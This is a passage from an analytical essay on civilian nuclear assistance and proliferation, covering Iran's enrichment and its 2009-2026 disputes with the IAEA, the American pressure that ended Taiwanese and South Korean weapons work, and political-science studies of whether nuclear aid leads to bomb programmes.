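Enrichment under inspection would have been legal, but Iran did not declare uranium it imported from China in 1991 or its early centrifuge tests. An exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, south of Tehran, in August 2002. Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists had also secretly irradiated uranium in the American reactor and separated tiny amounts of plutonium, which Iran admitted to the IAEA only in 2003.

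Iranian officials answer that they hid the purchases because the United States would have blocked them. This is quite plausible, given what happened in 1983 and 1992, but it can't explain work on the weapon itself. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had run an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. The IAEA reached a similar conclusion in 2015 and found that some relevant work had continued until 2009. Iran denies that it ever sought a bomb. Iraq had attacked Iran with chemical weapons in the 1980s while running a nuclear programme of its own, so Iran had a military motive unrelated to fuel.

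The size of the enrichment programme also fits the fuel argument badly. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and Iran's first-generation centrifuge does a little under one unit a year. If a plant discards waste at 0.3 percent uranium-235, the standard formula gives roughly these amounts:

- 7 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, a year's supply for the Tehran reactor: 265 units.
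- Enough 90 percent uranium for one bomb, by the IAEA's count: 5,400 units.
- A year's fuel for one large power reactor like the one at Bushehr: 110,000 units.

By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, which would have done some 16,000 units a year if all of them had been running. That is 60 times what the research reactor needed, about a seventh of what Bushehr needed, and enough for about three bombs. Iran could reply that every industry starts small and that it meant to build many more machines. But Russia, which took over the construction of Bushehr in the 1990s, had already contracted to fuel it.

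### What America contributed

Brookings' *Sixty years of Atoms for Peace and Iran's nuclear program* argues that Atoms for Peace laid the foundations of Iran's programme by providing technology and education. The argument is strong on education, because Iran had hardly any nuclear engineers before the Shah sent students abroad, and some of those students later ran its programme. But they mostly learned reactor engineering, and the enrichment programme relied on centrifuges, which no American had taught them to build.

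American technology mattered less. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann told History.com that much of the infrastructure from those years could also serve to produce plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. Iran did use the hot cells and the reactor for plutonium experiments, but the quantities were far too small for a weapon, and neither facility contributed to enrichment. The Tehran reactor's real significance is symbolic, according to Deccan Herald's *How the United States helped create Iran's nuclear program*, written during the strikes of June 2025.

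Khan supplied the first centrifuges, China supplied the first uranium gas, and Iranian engineers developed the later centrifuges by improving on Khan's designs. Iran also received $15 million in technical assistance from the IAEA between 1997 and 2007, according to an American audit cited by NTI. This worried members of Congress because the United States helps to fund that assistance. No one has shown that the money went into enrichment, and the sum was small compared with what Iran itself spent.

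The reactor's suppliers could not have foreseen that its need for more 20 percent enriched fuel would also give Iran a civilian reason to enrich uranium far beyond the level that power stations use.

### The swap of 2009

In June 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it needed new fuel for the reactor. The United States saw a chance to get Iran's enriched uranium out of the country. That October the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, put forward a plan that the United States, Russia and France supported. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to about 3.5 percent, to Russia in one shipment. Russia would enrich it further, to just under 20 percent, and France would make it into about 120 kilograms of fuel, which Iran would receive about a year later.

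The 1,200 kilograms were most of Iran's stock. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the gas by weight, so at 3.5 percent enrichment the shipment would have contained about 28 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than one bomb's worth. Without it, Iran would have needed many months to rebuild a stock large enough for a weapon. In return, Iran would have got its fuel, and the other governments would have implicitly accepted its enrichment at that level.

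Iranian negotiators agreed to the plan in principle in Geneva on 1 October. Politicians in Tehran, including rivals of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then attacked it because Iran would have to hand over its uranium first and trust foreigners to return it as fuel. Some cited Eurodif. Iran asked instead to exchange uranium for finished fuel in smaller batches on its own soil. The other governments refused because they mainly wanted to remove the uranium quickly.

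In February 2010 Iran began enriching to nearly 20 percent at Natanz, saying the reactor needed the fuel. Turkey and Brazil revived the swap in May, and Iran agreed to deposit 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Turkey. By then Iran's stock had roughly doubled, so the shipment would have removed only about half of it, and Iran meant to continue enriching to 20 percent. The United States went ahead with new UN sanctions in June. The Turkish attempt left all sides unsatisfied, according to the Atlantic Council's *Seven things to know about the potential for resumed Iran nuclear negotiations*.

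Iran did make the fuel, and loaded the first of it into the reactor in 2012. But by the end of 2013 it had produced about 300 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, enough to run the reactor for more than forty years at 7 kilograms a year. The stock also put Iran much closer to weapons grade, because making one kilogram at 90 percent takes only 4.5 kilograms at 20 percent.

### The limits of 2015

Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent under an interim deal in January 2014. In July 2015 it accepted longer-lasting limits in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, an agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. That stock would contain less than 8 kilograms of uranium-235, under a third of the amount needed for a bomb. For ten years Iran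 would run only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

Under the deal, the other parties also agreed to help Iran buy 20 percent enriched fuel abroad for the Tehran research reactor, and Russia delivered it in small shipments. Iran kept a small enrichment plant under close inspection, but the reactor no longer gave it a reason to enrich further. American officials estimated that the deal's limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

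Critics objected that the limits would expire and that Iran would keep its centrifuges and expertise. But the deal failed because President Donald Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although Iran was complying, and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. It resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent that April, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. It said the 60 percent uranium was for medical isotopes, which would have required only a small fraction of what it made.

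On 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, 184.1 kilograms at up to 20 percent and 6,024.4 kilograms at up to 5 percent, all as gas, according to IAEA figures that Davenport cites. The 60 percent material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs. It was close to weapons grade, since 1.5 kilograms of it yields one kilogram at 90 percent. American intelligence agencies still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

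### Strikes and the end of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement by failing to resolve questions that the agency had pursued for more than six years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and has since allowed some visits to undamaged sites, but none to the three bombed ones.

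A deal in Cairo that September briefly reopened some sites to inspectors, including the Tehran reactor and Bushehr, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). The same month, European governments restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. Even so, inspectors examined the hot cells at the Tehran reactor on 22 December.

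The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum setting a 17 August deadline for a final agreement. They missed it, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Between June and September Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear site. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained about this in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), and the IAEA's board then reported Iran to the Security Council, the first referral in 20 years.

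Inspectors visited Bushehr in September 2026 but no other site. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote in a report of 13 November that the agency could not rule out a diversion of declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency does not know where the 440.9 kilograms are. Nor does it know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced just before the first strikes, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* (2026). Grossi told the Security Council in October that he had seen no evidence of repairs at the damaged sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

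Iran argues that it does not have to admit inspectors while the United States threatens to bomb the places they inspect, and it accuses the IAEA of passing information to its enemies. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Savage Minds, 2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that inspections would not resume until the IAEA condemned the attacks. The four Western governments reply that no member can suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. They are right, since the agreement has no exception for war. But inspection depends on governments reporting where their material is, and after two rounds of strikes Iran has good reason to think that such information helps an attacker. The strikes destroyed much of the equipment, and most of what outsiders knew about the uranium is now out of date.

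### Fuel in place of enrichment

At the talks in February 2026, the United States again offered Iran fuel. Its envoy, Steve Witkoff, proposed that Iran stop enriching for ten years while the United States paid for its fuel, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. Davenport, who had access to transcripts of Witkoff's briefings, describes an offer of free fuel for Iran's research reactors. Witkoff said Iran called the offer "an assault on our dignity", and he took the refusal as proof that it wanted enrichment for a bomb.

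Davenport thinks Witkoff misread Iran's position. Iran had always rejected a complete end to enrichment, and it had little reason to trust the United States, which had left the last deal and joined an attack during negotiations. She also points out that American fuel would require a new agreement for cooperation, which Congress could block, and that Witkoff apparently had no plan for this. The IAEA's reserve in Kazakhstan would not have helped the Tehran reactor either, because it holds uranium for power stations.

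Iran's own proposal was hard to defend as a fuel plan. After a pause of several years, it wanted to run up to 30 cascades (linked groups) of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges, enriching to as much as 20 percent for the Tehran reactor and others it hoped to build. Those roughly 5,000 machines could do perhaps 25,000 separative work units a year, nearly a hundred times what the existing reactor needs. Iran did offer not to accumulate enriched gas, which would have slowed a rush to a bomb, and Davenport treats the plan as an opening bid. In the same talks, Iran also suggested enriching to only 1.5 percent or sharing a plant in Iran with Arab countries, according to *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026).

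American officials were reportedly willing to consider limited enrichment for the Tehran reactor. In an analysis published the same day, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours pressure on Iran, called this a grave mistake because even a token programme would preserve the equipment and skills for a larger one (FDD (2026)). This is the old objection to letting a recipient own the means of production, and it is sound. But Iran already has the skills, so a ban would now depend on inspectors finding a hidden plant, which they can't do without access.

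The offers continued after the war. In June an American official said that his government was "not bothered at all" by civilian power plants in Iran if it dismantled whatever could help it make a weapon, according to IANS's *US Open to Iran Civilian Nuclear Program in Broader Deal* (2026). The United States again offered fuel in September, according to Fakti.bg's *US says ready to provide Iran with nuclear fuel*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took a middle position. He told Reuters that Iran should be able to enrich to about 3 percent under reliable inspection, 72news.ru reported at the start of December. He described this as the treaty's rule, but the treaty sets no percentage.

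Iran already depends on foreign fuel for its nuclear electricity. Bushehr, its only nuclear power station, runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. Under a 2005 agreement the used fuel goes back to Russia, so Iran cannot extract the plutonium. These terms are close to the ones the United States set for research reactors in 1955. Iran accepted them from Russia, which did not ask it to give up enrichment.

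## Taiwan and South Korea: supply used as leverage against weapons work

Cutting off supplies did not stop India or Iran. Taiwan and South Korea both began weapons work around 1970 and gave it up under American pressure, Taiwan only after breaking several promises. But they relied on the United States for much more than reactors, including loans, arms and protection against hostile neighbours, so it takes some care to work out which kind of dependence gave Washington its influence.

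### Taiwan's Canadian reactor

In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt reactor of the same model as India's CIRUS. IAEA inspectors visited the reactor at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), near Taipei. Taiwan had ratified the NPT in 1970, but the United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing the next year. The agency then kept inspecting under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

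In November 1972, nine months after President Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing, American intelligence agencies concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. They thought the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. They doubted that Taiwan would test or stockpile weapons, because it might lose American support. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) includes the estimate in a collection of declassified documents, which is the source for most of what follows on Taiwan in that decade.

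Taiwan also needed a way to separate the plutonium. INER was building a "hot laboratory" for radioactive work, which a Taiwanese official said could produce only about 15 grams of plutonium a year, according to the Taipei Times (1999). At that rate, making enough for one weapon would have taken more than 500 years. But between 1972 and 1974 Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium, roughly ten loads for a reactor of this type, and it was also looking for a proper reprocessing plant in Europe. In October 1973 American officials learned that it had approached Belgian and French companies. They sent a team of experts, and Taiwan's foreign minister told the team that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea.

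### The demands of 1976 and 1977

By the summer of 1976 American embassies were reporting that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. The IAEA's head of inspections had also found signs of secret reprocessing work at INER. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, insisted that no reprocessing take place on the island. On 12 September Taiwan promised in writing to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo repeated the promise to Unger in person. Within four months INER was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology.

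An American team visited in January 1977 and said that Washington was becoming stricter about such research. INER's managers "sat in deep silence for several minutes". Soon afterwards an inspector, probably from the IAEA, told an American official that he had found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that the safeguards did not cover. Nobody found any fuel missing, but INER could have used the exit to remove fuel unseen.

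In March the new Carter administration sent Chiang a list of demands. Taiwan was to shut down the reactor, transfer all its plutonium to the United States, and end work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water. It was to place every nuclear plant, present and future, under its cooperation agreement with the United States, whoever supplied it. It was also to avoid any activity that Washington, after consulting Taiwan, judged useful for a nuclear explosive, a power that Canada and the United States had lacked in India.

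Chiang accepted in April. INER closed the hot laboratory, ended its reprocessing contract and shut down the reactor, announcing that the shutdown was for routine maintenance. Only a few INER officials knew this was a cover story. The United States agreed to a restart but required arrangements for the used fuel, which it later offered to take itself. Taiwan also agreed to convert the reactor to low-enriched uranium. This would have reduced the plutonium the reactor made and left it dependent on a fuel Taiwan could not produce, so the South African uranium would no longer have helped.

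In 1978 another American team suspected that a military laboratory, the Chungshan Institute, was secretly working on enrichment. Chiang, now president, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He then gave a broader promise than before, saying that Taiwan had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

### Chang Hsien-yi and the closure of 1988

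The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in January 1979. That month, the departing American embassy reported that a senior Taiwanese official had argued at a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". The defence treaty between the two expired a year later, and some work continued in the 1980s. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), Taiwan had not decided to build a bomb, but wanted everything it needed to build one within a few months, before China or the United States could intervene.

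Washington learned of this work from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, whom the CIA had recruited. *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, by Lo and Chung, reported that Chang later said the plans included small nuclear weapons in the spare fuel tanks of Taiwan's fighter jets. According to Focus Taiwan, Chang told an interviewer that he left because he feared ambitious politicians would use such weapons.

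The CIA took Chang and his family to the United States in January 1988. President Chiang died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressured his successor, Lee Teng-hui. American officials visited INER and found hot cells that broke the earlier agreements, though Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. They insisted that Taiwan dismantle the cells and permanently close the reactor, and Lee signed another renunciation of weapons research. The United States also removed the heavy water the reactor needed to run, a sensible precaution given that Taiwan had broken earlier agreements. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* lists State Department cables from June 1988 about shipping the heavy water to America.

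### South Korea and the French plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. President Park Chung-hee, a general who had ruled since the early 1960s, objected strongly. He had seen Washington respond cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969, and he came to believe that it might abandon his country if wider American interests required it. He launched a secret nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) bases this account of Park's motives on interviews that the historian Se Young Jang used, since few South Korean records of the decision seem to exist.

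Park told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, and American officials heard about it. In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons. A French diplomat then confirmed that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Canadian diplomats, whose country was selling Seoul a power reactor, passed on what they learned. According to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017), a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, noted in early 1975 that "something is clearly afoot".

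Washington therefore found out largely because Park had to buy abroad what he could not make at home. The same was true of Taiwan in the 1970s, when diplomats in Europe heard about its approaches to manufacturers. Safeguards contributed less, because neither country had yet diverted any nuclear material for an inspector to find missing.

South Korean officials described the small French plant as a training laboratory. In October 1975 their ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued that it was too small to make weapons material. American officials replied that, if it ran without interruption, it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two and a half weapons by the IAEA's count, and Hahm admitted that this was "devastating".

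The plant would also need used fuel. In 1975 South Korea accepted the American view that their existing cooperation agreement barred it from reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors without American consent. Canada obtained a similar veto as a condition of its own reactor sale. With both vetoes in force, South Korea could lawfully supply the plant only with fuel from a reactor bought elsewhere, and French companies were already discussing reactor sales in Seoul.

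### The American threat

South Korea refused to cancel the plant in September and October 1975. Its ministers asked why Japan could buy a much larger one from France without having ratified the NPT, which South Korea had done that April. Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, answered that Japan did not border North Korea. This was a fair point about the risk, but he was in effect telling an ally that the rules depended on its location.

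On 18 November two of Henry Kissinger's senior aides at the State Department proposed a tougher line in *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975). They recommended telling South Korea that if it went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, a power reactor that South Korea wanted to buy. The administration would also confirm its veto over reprocessing American fuel and warn that future nuclear cooperation could suffer. The memo ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, stopping private nuclear trade or threatening the security relationship.

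The State Department's science bureau questioned how far the United States could legitimately press a treaty member to give up a small plant consistent with peaceful aims. Sneider wanted to ask Park for a delay of two or three years while hinting that Washington understood his interest in a weapons option. Habib and Lord thought this would condone the programme. Kissinger approved the tougher approach on 2 December.

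The pressure worked quickly. On 14 January 1976 the deputy prime minister, Nam Duck-woo, told Sneider that his government was close to reversing its decision, but he asked the Americans not to rush it and wanted assurances of help in return (*US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, 1976). *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports that South Korean foreign ministry papers also place Park's retreat in early 1976. France had already said that it would not object if the French company Saint-Gobain recovered the roughly $4 million it had spent (Lodal and Elliott, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*). Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow" (History News Network, *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*).

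### Credit, fuel or the alliance

The reactor credits were the only loss the Americans put a figure on, and the threat to withhold them was credible. Congressional committees had already told the administration that they were unlikely to approve the money unless South Korea cancelled the plant. Habib and Lord thought Seoul had until then assumed that Washington was bluffing and would give way. Kissinger could now present the loss of the credits as something he could hardly prevent.

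The American veto over used fuel was more useful as leverage than the supply of fresh fuel, because the veto made the French plant pointless as well as costly. The United States did not threaten to stop fresh fuel deliveries it had already contracted for, and it had little to cut off because South Korea had not yet finished its American reactor.

American pressure depended on the other suppliers. Habib and Lord acknowledged that the United States had less leverage whenever South Korea could buy elsewhere, and they worried that withholding credits would send orders to the French. Canada backed the Americans, and France promised not to hurry the contract. Iran, by contrast, bought from A. Q. Khan, over whom Washington had no such influence.

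Other writers credit the military alliance with stopping the weapons work. Peter Hayes and Chung-in Moon, in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, write that the United States threatened to rupture the alliance if South Korea did not stop. This seems to contradict the November memo, but the talking points attached to it were less restrained. The ambassador was to tell South Korean ministers that a plutonium plant "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". South Korea relied on American troops, so its ministers would have understood the threat. In May 1976, after the retreat over the plant, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, reportedly told his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review the whole relationship if the weapons work went on.

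The alliance also explains why Park wanted a bomb. In July 1975 Jan Lodal and David Elliott, of the National Security Council staff, pointed out that stopping the plant would not remove Park's basic reasons for wanting weapons. Some research continued. According to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020), Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, closed the institutes that had worked on weapons and missiles only in 1982. By then President Ronald Reagan had assured Chun that American troops would stay, reversing President Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw ground forces.

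Threatening to withdraw protection from an ally can backfire, because a government that fears abandonment has more reason to want its own bomb. This may be why American officials preferred to start with the credits. Withholding them was a limited penalty, tied to a particular plant, that officials could carry out without endangering South Korea. But Seoul probably gave in so fast because it saw that the alliance was at stake as well as the $249 million.

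The argument that the alliance gave the United States its leverage is less clear for Taiwan. By 1988 the United States had no defence treaty with Taiwan that it could threaten to end, though it still sold the island arms. It had also helped Taiwan build six power reactors, which supplied about half of the island's electricity by the mid-1980s, and the 1978 Act let the United States stop nuclear exports to a country that broke its agreements. The records of what American officials told Lee were still secret when Burr wrote, so nobody outside government could tell whether they mentioned arms sales or nuclear exports.

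### Miller's explanation of why sanctions seem to fail

The political scientist Nicholas Miller has tried to measure the effect of such threats across many countries. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. He attributes much of the decline to an American policy, begun in 1976, of making military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb.

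Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions can stop weapons programmes before they start, so it is misleading to judge the policy by the countries that were sanctioned, most of which carried on. Suppose that ten governments consider building a bomb, and seven of them rely heavily on American trade and arms. If the threat of sanctions is believable, those seven never start. The other three expect sanctions and decide that they can bear them, so they start, are sanctioned and continue. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives three failures and no successes, although the policy prevented seven of the ten possible programmes.

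In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) finds statistical evidence that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue weapons once the sanctions policy was in place. He argues that, in exceptional cases, a threat can also stop a programme that has already begun, if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of punishment. Taiwan is one of his cases, and South Korea in 1975 seems to fit as well, since its leaders expected Washington to back down.

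His other detailed case is Pakistan, which had ordered a reprocessing plant from the same French company as South Korea. France withdrew from that contract too, but Pakistan turned to Khan's centrifuges. The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979 and restored it two years later because it needed help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. A supplier that needs the recipient's help will find it harder to carry out its threats.

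American protection could also explain Miller's result, because countries that depend on the United States are often its allies and may not want a bomb of their own. The timing is good evidence against this, since the alliances existed before the late 1970s and the drop in new programmes came afterwards. But exporters also tightened their rules in those years, which made it harder for any country to start a programme. Miller also counts military and economic support together, so his result does not show that a threat to nuclear supply would be enough by itself.

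### South Korea's demand for enrichment and reprocessing

South Korea's nuclear agreement with the United States still bars it from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel without American consent. The 2015 agreement, which replaced one from 1974, let South Korea send used fuel abroad for reprocessing and recognised its research on pyroprocessing, a method that treats used fuel in molten salt, according to *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park Robyug, 2025). Seoul now wants to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel at home for its power stations.

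The complaint of 1975 has returned, this time with Saudi Arabia as the comparison. After the United States signed a nuclear deal that would allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, the Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) asked for the same treatment for South Korea. The argument has some force, because South Korea has run power reactors since the 1970s and Saudi Arabia has none. American officials have long feared that concessions to Seoul would make it harder to refuse other countries and to press North Korea to disarm.

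South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines. In a joint statement of November 2025, the United States approved their construction and promised to work on finding fuel. Submarine fuel is a problem for inspectors because Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a country take nuclear material out of inspection for a non-explosive military use. By September 2026 South Korea had told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss such an arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

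The two governments are negotiating on very different terms from those of 1975, when the United States could threaten to withhold $249 million. South Korea has promised to invest $350 billion in America in return for lower tariffs, and President Donald Trump has named eight large reactors on American soil among the projects, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). A South Korean vice-minister called the investments "closely linked to security matters". At the end of October an American official saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing but said many issues remained, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. He also said his country needed experienced Korean companies to expand its own nuclear industry. The first round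 of talks took place in June 2026 and the second was due in July, but on 30 October South Korean officials still had no date for it.

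## What studies of all recipient countries find

India, Iran, Taiwan and South Korea all did some weapons work, so their histories can't show how often civilian help leads to a bomb. Most recipients never tried to build one. Denmark, Greece, Norway and Portugal had research reactors, but none built even a nuclear power station. To estimate the risk, political scientists compare every country, year by year, and check whether those that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme. Their results conflict, largely because they count different things as help.

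### Civilian agreements

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that every kind of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

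Fuhrmann had tested the idea in his 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, using Cox regression, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients stay well under different treatments. He applied it to how long countries go without starting a weapons programme. The method compares each country that starts a programme with those that had not yet started one, and estimates whether that country had received more help.

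He gives two reasons why help might matter. It supplies equipment and trained people, which make a bomb cheaper, and it creates a nuclear bureaucracy with an interest in doing more. A crisis might then persuade a government to build a bomb when it would not have persuaded one starting from nothing. India fits this account well, because Bhabha's department had its reactor, staff and influence long before any prime minister authorised a device.

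But the number of agreements is a rough measure of help. One agreement may provide a reactor and another an exchange of lecturers. Some led to nothing. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data that had signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. A running total also treats help as permanent, although reactors close and trained people retire or emigrate.

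### Sensitive assistance and the dispute of 2010

Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, studied the risk from a much smaller group of transfers. He called help "sensitive" if it involved designing or building a weapon, handing over a significant quantity of fissile material, or building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. By his count, six countries had given such help to twelve others. He argued in his 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb* that this help made the recipients more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

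With only twelve recipients, one or two unusual countries can change the result. These are also the transfers that a government already seeking a bomb would want most. South Korea's Park Chung-hee sought a French reprocessing plant after he had launched his weapons programme, so the programme led to the request for help. This order of events is less of a problem for Kroenig than for Fuhrmann, because Kroenig mainly asks whether help leads to a finished bomb, not whether it makes a government want one. But the most determined governments may be the best both at finding a supplier and at completing the work without one.

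In *Correspondence* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor challenged Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it, and he replied there. If only sensitive help is dangerous, as Kroenig's findings suggest, then the research agreements of 1955 were fairly safe, because the United States kept the enrichment and reprocessing plants to itself. If training and research reactors are dangerous too, as Fuhrmann's findings suggest, withholding those plants was not enough.

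Fuhrmann kept his broad claim and extended it in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, in which he separated the agreements by type and found that those on nuclear power were also associated with more weapons programmes. The matter is hard to settle from agreements alone because Israel, Pakistan, Iran and Taiwan all received both ordinary and sensitive help.

### Technical aid from the IAEA

In a special journal issue introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined help from the IAEA itself. They compared the agency's national aid projects from 1972 onwards with weapons programmes up to 2000. Most of the money went to areas such as medicine, farming and safety, but Brown and Kaplow concentrated on the small share that went to finding and processing uranium, making reactor fuel, and designing or running reactors. These projects did not include enrichment or reprocessing,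 which the agency stopped supporting in 1977.

The average country had 0.7 such projects under way in a year, and the statistical model put its chance of having a weapons programme at 0.14 percent. With 4.1 projects, the chance was more than five times as high, but still only 0.75 percent. The increase was much larger for a country that already had other reasons to want a bomb. With everything else set to Iran's situation in 2000, the additional projects raised the chance by 12 percentage points.

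Once the model included the agency's aid, neither Fuhrmann's agreements nor Kroenig's sensitive transfers had a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance would seldom produce. The data begin in 1972, after India and Israel had received most of the foreign help that mattered to their weapons, so this result doesn't refute Fuhrmann or Kroenig.

The IAEA was not screening these projects carefully. Retired officials told Brown and Kaplow that, before 2005, the inspection department reviewed projects only after the fact. Between 1998 and 2006 the US government identified 1,565 projects that might help a weapons programme, and only 3 percent of them had any description beyond a title. The IAEA also spent about $400,000 between 1987 and 1994 helping North Korea look for uranium.

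### Power stations

Miller asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations become more likely to seek a bomb. He left out research reactors because many countries that have them never build anything larger, and because the current debate, especially in the Middle East, is about power stations. His data cover every country in every year from 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity, to 2000.

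Countries with a working power reactor started a weapons programme in 0.17 percent of years, and countries without one in 0.25 percent. If reactors under construction are included, the order reverses, with 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 percent for those without. These percentages imply only 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in countries that were building or running a power reactor. One of the four was Iran's, which began while the reactor at Bushehr was unfinished. When Miller left Iran out, the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance.

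Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. After adjusting for this, Miller found that the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries with reactors built or under construction. Having an industrial base made the odds about seven times as high. Seven of his nine versions of the analysis linked power reactors to a lower risk, and none of the nine results was statistically significant.

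Miller acknowledges that such rare events limit what the statistics can detect. One new programme in 592 years of reactor operation, summed across countries, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9 percent a year, nearly four times the rate in countries without reactors. His results therefore don't rule out a sizeable effect, but they provide no evidence of one.

He also looked at the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954. Four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. The comparison depends heavily on North Korea, which he puts in the group without programmes although it had a reactor project that never produced electricity. Moving it to the other group makes the figures five of ten and two of seven.

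Miller argues that power stations make a bomb technically easier but politically harder, because they attract foreign attention and give a government something to lose. To test whether they attract attention, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated weapons work in 15 percent of assessments of countries with power reactors built or under construction, and in 52 percent of assessments of countries without them. They were not much more accurate about the countries with reactors, since they often overestimated those programmes instead, but a supplier who wants early warning would prefer overestimates to underestimates. The United States also imposed sanctions on weapon-seekers with energy programmes in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for the others.

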